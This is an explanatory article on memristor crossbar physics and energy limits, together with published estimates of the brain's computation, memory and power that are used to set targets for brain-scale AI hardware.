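# Energy and density limits of memristor hardware and the compute needed for brain-scale AI

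## Memristors, crossbars and the question of brain-scale hardware

A memristor is an electronic device with two terminals whose resistance depends on the voltages or currents it has received, and which keeps that resistance when the power is off. Engineers build grids of memristors to store a neural network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. The same grid can perform the network's multiplications by those weights, so the weights don't have to be moved to a separate processor. This is called in-memory computing.

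The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, connections whose strengths act as weights. Brain-scale hardware has about as many weights as the brain has synapses. The term describes only size, since a machine with 10^14 weights could still lack intelligence and a much smaller one might do everything a person can. With the brain's synapse count as a fixed target, one can use the measured properties of single memristors to estimate the power and chip area a machine of that size would need.

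A neuron is a cell that adds up the electrical signals it receives over time and, once the total passes a threshold, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's spike affects the next. The first cell releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and change the second cell's voltage. The strength of this effect varies between synapses, and learning changes it. *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this graded, adjustable strength among the features of synapses that matter most to hardware designers.

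### How a memristor stores a value

Many memristors work by growing a conductive filament through an insulator. *Actor–critic networks with analogue memristors mimicking reward-based learning* (Portner, Zellweger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such cell. It has two metal electrodes separated by an insulating layer of hafnium oxide and a conducting layer of another metal oxide, which serves as a reservoir of oxygen. A one-time initial voltage creates the filament, a path through the hafnium oxide rich in oxygen vacancies (places in the crystal where an oxygen atom is missing). Later pulses move vacancies, which raises or lowers the cell's conductance in small steps. In the group's tests, 200 pulses of 2.5 volts, each 1.5 microseconds long, raised the conductance, and 200 pulses of −2.7 volts, each 10 microseconds long, lowered it again. The vacancies stay in place between pulses, so the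 cell needs no power to hold its value.

Conductance is the inverse of resistance and is measured in siemens. One volt across 10 microsiemens drives 10 microamperes. To read a weight, a circuit applies a voltage too small to move the vacancies and measures the current. Most recent crossbar work uses conductances of about 1 to 100 microsiemens, according to *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Above that range, the currents become large and the wires lose voltage along their length. Far below it, the sensing circuits need more time or more precision. The filament is only a few nanometers across, which helps with packing devices tightly but also means that a single atom moving can noticeably change the conductance. This is one source of variability in these devices.

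Other memristors store the value differently:

- A phase-change cell uses heating pulses to switch a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a disordered one that conducts poorly, as Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) explain in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*.
- An interface-switching cell has no filament. Charge moves near the boundary between two materials and changes the height of the energy barrier that electrons must cross there. The hafnium-based version that Bakhit, Xie and colleagues (2026) built at Cambridge runs from about 2.5 to 140 nanosiemens, so even its highest conductance is about a seventh of the bottom of the usual crossbar range.
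- A ferroelectric cell stores its value in the electric polarization of a thin film, which a voltage can reverse. In a tunnel junction, such as the hafnium-zirconium oxide devices of You, Kim and colleagues (2026), the polarization affects how easily electrons tunnel through the film.

### Chua's memristor and the 2008 device

The word comes from the circuit theorist Leon Chua, who proposed the memristor in 1971 from an argument about symmetry. Circuit theory works with four quantities: voltage, current, charge and magnetic flux, the last of which equals voltage summed over time. A resistor ties voltage to current, a capacitor ties charge to voltage, and an inductor ties flux to current. Nothing tied flux to charge, and Chua supplied the missing element with the relation

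dφ = M dq

where φ is flux, q is charge and M is the "memristance", in ohms. Dividing both sides by a short interval of time turns this into v = M(q) · i, which is Ohm's law with a resistance that depends on the total charge that has flowed so far. If M is constant, the device is an ordinary resistor. In 1976 Chua and Sung Mo Kang widened the idea to "memristive systems", in which the resistance may depend on any internal state, such as temperature or the position of atoms.

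For decades this remained mathematics. Then in 2008 a group at Hewlett-Packard, Strukov, Snider and colleagues, in *The missing memristor found*, described a film of titanium dioxide with platinum contacts. One part of the film has many oxygen vacancies and conducts well, and the rest has few and conducts badly. Current pushes the boundary between the two parts along, and the resistance changes with it. When the fully "off" resistance is much larger than the fully "on" one, their model gives

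M(q) = R_off · (1 − μ · R_on · q / D²)

with μ the mobility of the vacancies and D the thickness of the film. The D² explains why the effect had been easy to overlook. It is a million times stronger in a film a few nanometers thick than in one of a few micrometers.

Chua accepted the device and later argued that all resistance-switching memories are memristors. Several physicists and engineers disagreed. Meuffels and Soni (2012), in *Fundamental Issues and Problems in the Realization of Memristors*, pointed out that vacancies would diffuse from the vacancy-rich region to the vacancy-poor one even with no voltage applied, so the device would gradually lose its stored state. Vongehr and Meng (2015), in *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found*, objected that the memristor Chua proposed in 1971 requires magnetism, while the laboratory devices do not. Abraham (2018), in *The case for rejecting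 the memristor as a fundamental circuit element*, went further and argued that neither device is fundamental.

*An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors* (Kim, Pershin and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence. The experiment put a capacitor in series with a memory cell and applied a voltage pulse. Once the capacitor has returned to zero charge, as much charge has flowed backward through the cell as forward, so an ideal memristor, whose resistance depends only on net charge, must return to its starting resistance. A copper and silicon dioxide cell that began at 53 kilohms was unchanged after a pulse that peaked at 0.4 volts, but a 1-volt pulse left it at 19.5 kilohms. Two types of commercial cell also failed the test, with most results more than 10% away from the starting resistance.

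On Chua's original definition, then, the critics look right, but this matters very little for hardware estimates. In *Memristors for the Curious Outsiders*, Caravelli and Carbajal (2018) distinguish the ideal memristor, a mathematical model, from the physical devices that share its name. An estimate needs only the measured conductances and energies of the physical devices. Failing the test is even an advantage, because every read passes some charge, so repeated reads in one direction would steadily shift the value stored in an ideal memristor. Di Ventra and Pershin (2013) add that an ideal memristor has no energy barrier between its states, so random fluctuations would make the stored value wander. Real cells have such a barrier, which is why a small voltage can read a cell but only a larger one can write it. Bakhit and colleagues estimate a barrier of 0.9 to 1.3 electronvolts for their cells,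 about 35 to 50 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature.

### Multiplication in a 2 × 2 crossbar

A crossbar is a set of row wires laid across a set of column wires, with a memristor at each crossing. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. The columns stay at zero volts, and a circuit at the foot of each one measures the current that flows out. Suppose row 1 carries 0.1 volts and row 2 carries 0.2 volts:

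| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.1 V) | 10 µS passes 1 µA | 50 µS passes 5 µA |
| Row 2 (0.2 V) | 40 µS passes 8 µA | 30 µS passes 6 µA |
| Current out of the column | 9 µA | 11 µA |

By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its conductance times the voltage across it. The currents from the cells in each column add together by Kirchhoff's current law, which says that the current leaving a junction of wires equals the current entering it. The two outputs, 9 and 11, are the product of the input vector (0.1, 0.2) and the matrix of conductances. The crossbar has done four multiply-accumulates at once, or eight operations if each multiplication and each addition counts as one. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiply-accumulates in a single step.

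Neural networks also need negative weights, and no passive device has a negative conductance. Designers commonly give each weight two memristors and subtract the second's current from the first's, so a pair set to 10 µS and 50 µS represents a weight of −40. The grid needs converters at its edges to turn digital inputs into analog voltages or pulses and the output currents back into digital numbers.

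The principle is older than the memristor. Jiang and colleagues trace it to ADALINE, a 1960 machine that used adjustable resistors as weights, and to a 22 × 22 resistor grid that Bell Labs made in 1989, with values fixed at manufacture. Memristors made the grid reprogrammable. In 2023 IBM presented a research chip with 64 cores, each holding 256 × 256 weights, for a total of about 4.2 million. Storing 10^14 weights would take about 24 million of these chips.

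### What it costs to move a weight

A conventional processor keeps most of a large network's weights in separate memory chips. Fetching them requires charging and discharging wires that are millimeters long or more, which uses far more energy than the arithmetic that follows. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy needed to access a byte in DRAM, the usual main memory, at about 100 times that needed to access a byte on the chip.

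Published figures for the energy needed to fetch a bit vary considerably with the type of memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (1 picojoule is 10^-12 joules) for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, or 20 to 40 picojoules per bit. By comparison, it gives 1.31 picojoules for one 32-bit arithmetic operation on a 7-nanometer chip. High-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside the processor in AI accelerators, uses much less energy per bit. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a new processor for language models, cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for the HBM3e generation.

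*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, which occupy 14 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the processor must fetch every weight, which takes 2.24 joules at 20 picojoules per bit. At two operations per weight and 1.31 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic takes about 0.018 joules, less than a hundredth as much. With HBM3e memory, the fetch falls to 0.39 joules, still some 20 times the arithmetic. At the HBM3e rate, fetching 10^14 weights once would take about 5,500 joules, so a machine that did it every second would draw 5.5 kilowatts for the fetching alone.

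These figures assume that the processor uses each weight once per fetch, but processors in data centers often reuse it. A server that handles 100 requests together can fetch a weight once and use it 100 times, which cuts the HBM3e energy from 55 picojoules per multiply-accumulate to about 0.55. The case for crossbars is therefore strongest where a machine works on one stream of input at a time, as a brain does.

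In a crossbar, the weights stay in place and only the inputs and outputs move. A 256 × 256 grid holds 65,536 weights but takes in only 256 numbers and produces 256. This arrangement takes space, because a crossbar needs a physical place for every weight in the network. A conventional processor can run any number of weights through the same few multipliers and keep the rest in cheap, dense memory. If the weights do not all fit in the crossbars, the machine has to rewrite its memristors as it runs, which cancels the saving from keeping the weights in place.

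### Landauer's principle and the two sums

Computing also has a theoretical minimum energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure merges two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise to compensate. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

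Present hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An operation that takes in two 32-bit numbers and keeps one 32-bit result discards about 32 bits, for which the minimum is roughly 10^-19 joules. A 7-nanometer chip uses 1.31 picojoules, more than ten million times as much. Landauer's principle does not set a useful floor for reading a memristor, because a read leaves the stored value in place. The relevant limit there is the current the circuit needs to distinguish the signal from the noise.

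A practical estimate therefore starts from measured devices, and it comes down to two sums:

**Area = number of weights × area per weight**

**Power = operations per second × energy per operation + idle power + communication power**

The area per weight must include every memristor the weight uses (two for a signed weight, and four in some IBM chips) and the weight's share of the converters and other circuits around the grid. Idle power is what the machine draws when it is not computing, and communication power is what it uses to send numbers between grids. The second sum does not include the number of weights, so two machines with 10^14 weights each can differ a hundredfold in power if one uses its weights a hundred times as often.

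At this scale, small changes in the area per weight or the energy per operation have large effects. With 10^14 weights, one square micrometer per weight requires 100 square meters of chip, while a square 100 nanometers on a side for each weight requires one square meter. At 10^15 operations per second, every picojoule per operation adds a kilowatt. An estimate can also easily be wrong by a factor of two because some authors count a multiply-accumulate as one operation and others as two.

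## Choosing the target: the brain's computation, memory and power

Estimating the hardware's area and power requires three figures for the brain: the operations it performs each second, the weights or bits it stores, and the watts it uses. Only the watts have been measured fairly directly. The other two figures depend on the machine's purpose, because a machine that matches people's abilities might need far less computation and memory than one that reproduces the brain's biology.

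Estimates of the brain's computation are usually given in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of that spread comes from differences in how closely the machine has to imitate the brain.

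### Counting spikes through synapses

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, is the most thorough attempt to narrow the range. Carlsmith uses the brain to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a person can, given the right software. A better design than the brain's might need fewer. He assumes that the computer has all the memory and memory bandwidth it needs, so his figures cover only computation, not memory or power.

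Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells well enough to reproduce its performance. A process inside a neuron matters here only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. Most of the calculation is a single product:

**FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike**

The low and high columns below are Carlsmith's, and the middle column takes the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

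| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^15** | **10^17** |

Roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each would give the brain 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. An average of 10,000 is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a human-scale model of the cerebellum, based on anatomical measurements, that has 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. A total of 1 to 3 × 10^14 therefore seems more likely than 10^15, though according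 to the same report, neuroscientists know surprisingly little about how many synapses human neurons have in different parts of the brain.

Many older estimates used a rate of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated from the energy available to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that its neurons average 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may miss large numbers of neurons that rarely fire.

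The last factor, the number of FLOP per spike at a synapse, is the least certain. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds that synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes one addition and no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike in case details matter, such as how each synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. One engineer estimates that modeling this effect alone takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires. This adds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s across the brain and leaves the overall range about the same.

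Of the three factors, the FLOP per spike affects the estimate most, because it varies by a factor of 100 while the other two vary by a factor of 10 each. Whether work is counted only when a spike arrives affects the estimate even more, though the formula doesn't show this choice. A simulation that updates every synapse once a millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, between 1,000 and 10,000 times the number of spikes. A crossbar can also save most of its read energy by activating rows only when their neurons spike, because a row with no voltage on it passes no current.

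### Estimates from vision and communication

The functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, Carlsmith applies this method to the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so Moravec's figure scales up to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. Neural networks that more accurately predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Moravec's figure leaves out much of what the retina does, and the networks may use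 far more computation than the job requires.

An estimate based on the visual cortex gives a narrower range but depends on more guesswork. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify one image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second, roughly the human rate. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that people use 1% of the visual cortex for the task. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes his inputs as "very made-up", so the overlap with the mechanistic range only weakly supports that range.

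The communication method starts from how much information the brain can move around. AI Impacts treats each spike through a synapse as one step along a connection in a network, and estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Supercomputers that run a standard test of such steps have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised the study, judged the brain's communication capacity to be no better than that of a V100, a graphics processor (GPU) that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. Both calculations assume that the brain balances communication and arithmetic the way man-made computers do, and there is little reason to expect this. Carlsmith did not check either calculation in detail.

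He also considers a loose upper bound from Landauer's principle, and judges overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 FLOP/s as its human benchmark. The 10^15 figure rests mainly on the spike count, because the other methods are too loose to change it much.

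### How much information the brain stores

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) argues for a much smaller machine. Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" on the computation needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough.

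Byrnes multiplies the low end of each factor in Carlsmith's estimate (10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike), which gives 10^13 FLOP per second. He then argues that programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip, without simulating neurons. He compares this to software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990. A program that copied the console almost perfectly strained a 3-gigahertz PC, but less exact copies that played the same games ran on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes suggests that writing the brain's methods directly might take perhaps 100 times less computation, and admits that he gives no justification for the number.

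His more surprising claim is about memory. He estimates that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 gigabytes. With 10^14 synapses, that is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The argument goes as follows:

1. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which Byrnes thinks would compress to about 100 gigabytes.
2. He guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much knowledge of the kind found in text as any one person does, so a person has about 1 gigabyte of it.
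3. That knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, he notes that 10 gigabytes is what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about a trillion bits, or 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized some 9,000 books, including phone directories. Byrnes thinks the text of those books might come to 3 gigabytes after compression, which would leave little of the earlier 10-gigabyte limit for everything else a person knows.

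His estimate depends mostly on the second step of his argument, which is a guess. If GPT-3 held only ten times as much verbal knowledge as a person, the estimate for the brain would be ten times higher. One commenter also objected that the comparison is circular because it assumes that a language model of GPT-3's size already stores everything that human-level language requires.

According to several other objections, a machine would need more than a small memory to use the brain's knowledge, even if that knowledge might fit in a small file. One is that a network that is still learning may need much more capacity than it ends up using. Byrnes came to accept this, and suggests that the spare capacity holds a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong. He thinks a machine could ignore those ideas most of the time and work from a compact version of the rest.

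Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI hardware, objects that compact storage requires extra computation. The brain activates only a small part of its large network at any moment, while a compressed network has to use most of its weights for every answer. Cannell accepts about 10^14 synaptic operations per second for the brain, but says that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrices. Running the brain's sparse network as dense matrices would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, because most of the multiplications would be by zero. Reading the weights at one byte per operation would also require 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can supply only 10^12, so Cannell estimates that one brain would need 100 of the cards.

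The visual cortex probably learns to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, so it may store hundreds of thousands of nearly identical edge detectors. Byrnes offers this as one reason the brain could have far more synapses than bits of knowledge. A commenter who works on AI chips replied that a machine processing all the patches at once also needs a copy for each, and estimated 68 terabytes of weights for the whole brain at one byte per connection. A crossbar could keep one copy and process the patches in turn, since electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. That would save chip area but little read energy, because the number of multiplications stays the same.

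For memristor hardware, Byrnes's storage figure is best treated as a lower limit that no one has yet shown to be achievable. His compute figure is easier to defend because it lies within Carlsmith's range, but the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argues instead for about 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses.

### Emulating a brain's biology

All of these estimates are for a machine that matches what people can do, which is easier than copying the brain itself. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces the same outputs through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would either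 have the memory or report that it was missing.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the same report, says an emulation must at least include nearly all of the brain's neurons, connect them according to an accurate map of the synapses, represent the different types of cell, and run at the timescale of spikes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* explains that this requires a scan of one particular brain's connections and their strengths, and separate knowledge of the rules by which neurons compute and change. A machine that only has to match human abilities needs neither, because it can learn its own weights.

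Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that it would need 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s of computation and 5 × 10^15 to 10^28 bits of storage, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The highest estimates apply if molecular processes inside cells matter. The three levels of detail that participants in the roadmap's workshop found most plausible would take 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts.

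Zanichelli and colleagues estimate two cases near the bottom of the range. In the simpler case, each neuron is a single point whose charge slowly leaks away between inputs. In the other, each neuron has five connected parts, with equations for the flow of ions through its membrane, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither case includes the lasting synaptic changes that form memories, so the emulated brain could not learn anything new. The web summary gives about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human-scale model.

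That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure, and the time step can account for most of the difference. These models typically update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, so 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^18 to 10^19 updates per second. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the computation by a factor of about 100 or more, though the savings shrink if many neurons fire at once.

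The largest model the report describes had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and its connections were inferred from brain scans far too coarse to show individual synapses. Models of this size are limited mainly by memory capacity and the links between chips, and less by arithmetic. Over the past two decades, peak processor speed has grown 3-fold every two years, while the speed of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. Crossbars would remove much of the traffic between memory and processor, but spikes would still have to travel between chips.

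### The brain's power budget

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20 watts, about 20% of the body's energy use. In infants the share is closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025).

Most of this energy does not go to computation in the narrow sense. Balasubramanian's (2021) commentary *Brain power* defines communication as moving information from one place to another unchanged, as the optic nerve does, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert (2020) divided the cortex's energy use this way in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* and found that communication used over 20 times as much as computation. Their revised audit, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance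 communication, a ratio of 35. These figures cover only the cortex and count energy as ATP, the molecule that powers cells, whereas the 20 watts is the energy in the glucose available to the whole brain.

The exact ratio is sensitive to assumptions, as the change from 20 to 35 suggests. It also depends on what counts as communication. Levy and Calvert include spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses, but Carlsmith's method treats a spike through a synapse as the basic unit of computation. Counting the chemical release as computation would lower the ratio. Still, communication uses far more energy than computation in both versions of the audit, so comparing the read energy of a memristor array with the brain's full 20 watts would be misleading. The machine's figure should also include the energy used to carry signals between distant regions, as the brain's does.

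The brain's 20 watts is a benchmark for efficiency, and a useful machine can exceed it if enough electricity is available. Byrnes points out that hardware using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Low, middle and high targets

The estimates above give three targets for the later calculation. In the table, one FLOP is one operation, so a multiply-accumulate still counts as two.

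| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match human abilities with compact software | Match human abilities with a brain-sized network | Simulate the brain's cells in real time |
| Operations per second | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^19 |
| Weights | 10^11 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Storage, in bits | 10^12 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^16 |
| Average uses of each weight per second | 500 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Energy per operation at 20 watts | 0.2 picojoules | 0.02 picojoules | 0.000002 picojoules |

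The low target combines Byrnes's compute figure with his revised memory figure, at about 10 bits per weight. It has only a thousandth of the weights that brain-scale hardware needs, but it shows how small the machine might be if Byrnes is right. The middle target is the best single choice for a brain-scale estimate. It uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and the lower, better-supported synapse count. It assumes about 5 bits of storage per synapse, close to the minimum of 4.7 that Carlsmith cites from a 2015 study of synapse sizes.

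The high target takes its computation and storage from Zanichelli and colleagues and its weights from the top of the synapse range. Crossbars could do only part of this computation, because much of it is solving equations for each neuron and synapse, and the machine would need far more than the brain's 20 watts. Even the middle target is demanding at 20 watts. It allows 0.02 picojoules per operation, including communication, which is about 1/65 of what a 7-nanometer chip uses for 32-bit arithmetic.

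## The energy needed to read a memristor

At 20 watts, the middle target allows 40 femtojoules for each multiply-accumulate (1 femtojoule, or fJ, is 10^-15 joules). This includes the energy used by the memristors, the converters and the links between crossbars. The memristors' share depends on the voltage, the conductance and the length of the read, and electrical noise limits how far a designer can reduce all three.

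### Heat in one device

Power is voltage times current, so a memristor with conductance G under a voltage V gives off heat at a rate of V²G, and a read that lasts t seconds takes

**E = V² G t**

At 0.2 volts, 10 microsiemens and 10 nanoseconds, this comes to 4 fJ. At 0.1 microsiemens, it is 40 attojoules (aJ, 10^-18 joules). A signed weight made of two memristors uses up to twice as much energy, so at 10 microsiemens the pair would use at most a fifth of the allowance.

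The formula assumes one pulse per input, but many devices need more. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (Gross, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that most resistive memories obey Ohm's law accurately only at voltages below about 0.2 volts and conductances above about 100 microsiemens. Outside that range, doubling the voltage doesn't exactly double the current, so the device multiplies an analog voltage inaccurately. Designers often avoid this problem by applying a single fixed voltage and feeding in the input one bit at a time. An 8-bit input then takes eight reads, so the energy can grow from 4 fJ to 32 fJ.

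The right value for G is the average conductance across the stored weights, which can be far below the maximum because most weights in a trained network are close to zero. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, Gross and colleagues use an average of about 2% of the maximum. The lowest conductance a device can hold therefore affects the energy more than the highest.

### The thermal-noise floor

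Electrons in any resistor above absolute zero move at random, which adds a small fluctuation to the current. A longer read averages out more of this fluctuation. *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation* (Agarwal, Quach and colleagues, 2016) uses this to derive the least energy needed to read a column of N memristors. For simplicity, it assumes that every device has the same conductance G and voltage V.

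1. The column gives off N · V²G · t of heat.
2. The thermal noise in its current has a mean square of N · 4kTG / t, with k and T as in Landauer's limit.
3. The signal to be detected is α · VG, where VG is the current through one device and α is a number between 1 and N.
4. Dividing the squared signal by the squared noise gives SNR² = α²V²Gt / (4kTN), so the read must last t = SNR² · 4kTN / (α²V²G).
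5. Putting this time into step 1 gives the minimum energy for the column:

**E = 4kT · (N²/α²) · SNR²**

Voltage and conductance both cancel out of the read energy. Halving the conductance halves the power, but the read must last twice as long to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

The value of α depends on how the currents add up. If every input and weight is positive, the total is around N times the current of one device. The circuit has to measure only that total, to within 1% for a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, so α is N. If the signs are mixed, most of the currents cancel, although all N devices still contribute noise. A sum of N random positive and negative terms typically has a size of √N, so α is √N. If the circuit must detect a change in any single device, as a digital calculation would, α is 1.

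For 1,000 devices at room temperature and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the floors are:

| What the circuit detects | α | Energy per column | Energy per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of positive terms | 1,000 | 0.17 fJ | 0.17 aJ |
| Sum of mixed signs | about 32 | 170 fJ | 0.17 fJ |
| Change in one device | 1 | 170,000 fJ | 170 fJ |

Agarwal and colleagues' most striking result, in the first row, is that the energy to read a column doesn't depend on its length. Neural networks seldom get this benefit. In the ResNet-50 layer that Gross and colleagues simulate, all the inputs are zero or positive, but the weights have both signs, so the products still cancel. The second row applies better to most networks, and in that row the energy per device is the same for any column length.

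The 40 aJ read at 0.1 microsiemens is below this floor and would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 49 in a column with mixed signs. Reaching a ratio of 100 requires reading for a little over 40 nanoseconds instead of 10, which raises the energy to 0.17 fJ. The 4 fJ read at 10 microsiemens is well above the floor.

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, because they depend on the bandwidth of the measurement, which is the range of frequencies from which it collects noise. Agarwal and colleagues take the bandwidth to be 1/t, or 100 megahertz for a 10-nanosecond read. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (Trejo Pizzo, 2025) uses 50 megahertz for a read of that length, which would halve the floor.

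Other kinds of noise raise the floor. Trejo Pizzo includes shot noise, which arises because a current consists of separate electrons that arrive at irregular intervals. At 0.2 volts, the formula gives shot noise about four times the power of thermal noise, which would raise the floor fivefold. The full amount applies to devices in which electrons cross a barrier one at a time, and a metal-like filament should have less. Flicker noise, a slow wandering of the current, grows in proportion to the current. A higher voltage or a longer read does little to reduce its effect, but a circuit can remove part of it by measuring twice in quick succession and subtracting.

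### What an extra bit of output costs

An output with b bits has 2^b levels, so with each extra bit the noise must be half as large relative to the signal. The noise-limited energy is proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so each extra bit quadruples it. The table below applies this to a column with mixed signs, setting the signal-to-noise ratio equal to the number of levels and the voltage to 0.2 volts.

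| Output bits | Least energy per device | Read time at 0.1 µS | Read time at 10 µS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 aJ | 1 ns | 0.01 ns |
| 6 | 68 aJ | 17 ns | 0.2 ns |
| 8 | 1.1 fJ | 270 ns | 2.7 ns |
| 10 | 17 fJ | 4.3 µs | 43 ns |
| 12 | 280 fJ | 69 µs | 0.7 µs |

At 12 bits, overcoming thermal noise alone takes seven times the 40 fJ allowance. Even the 8-bit figure is optimistic, because it assumes levels only one standard deviation of noise apart, which are easy to confuse. Trejo Pizzo separates neighboring levels by six standard deviations, which gives about one error in a billion readings. That takes 36 times as much energy, or 39 fJ per device at 8 bits, nearly the whole allowance. Neural networks tolerate small errors in their sums, so such a wide margin is probably unnecessary, but it shows how much an "8-bit" energy estimate depends on the noise margin its author assumes.

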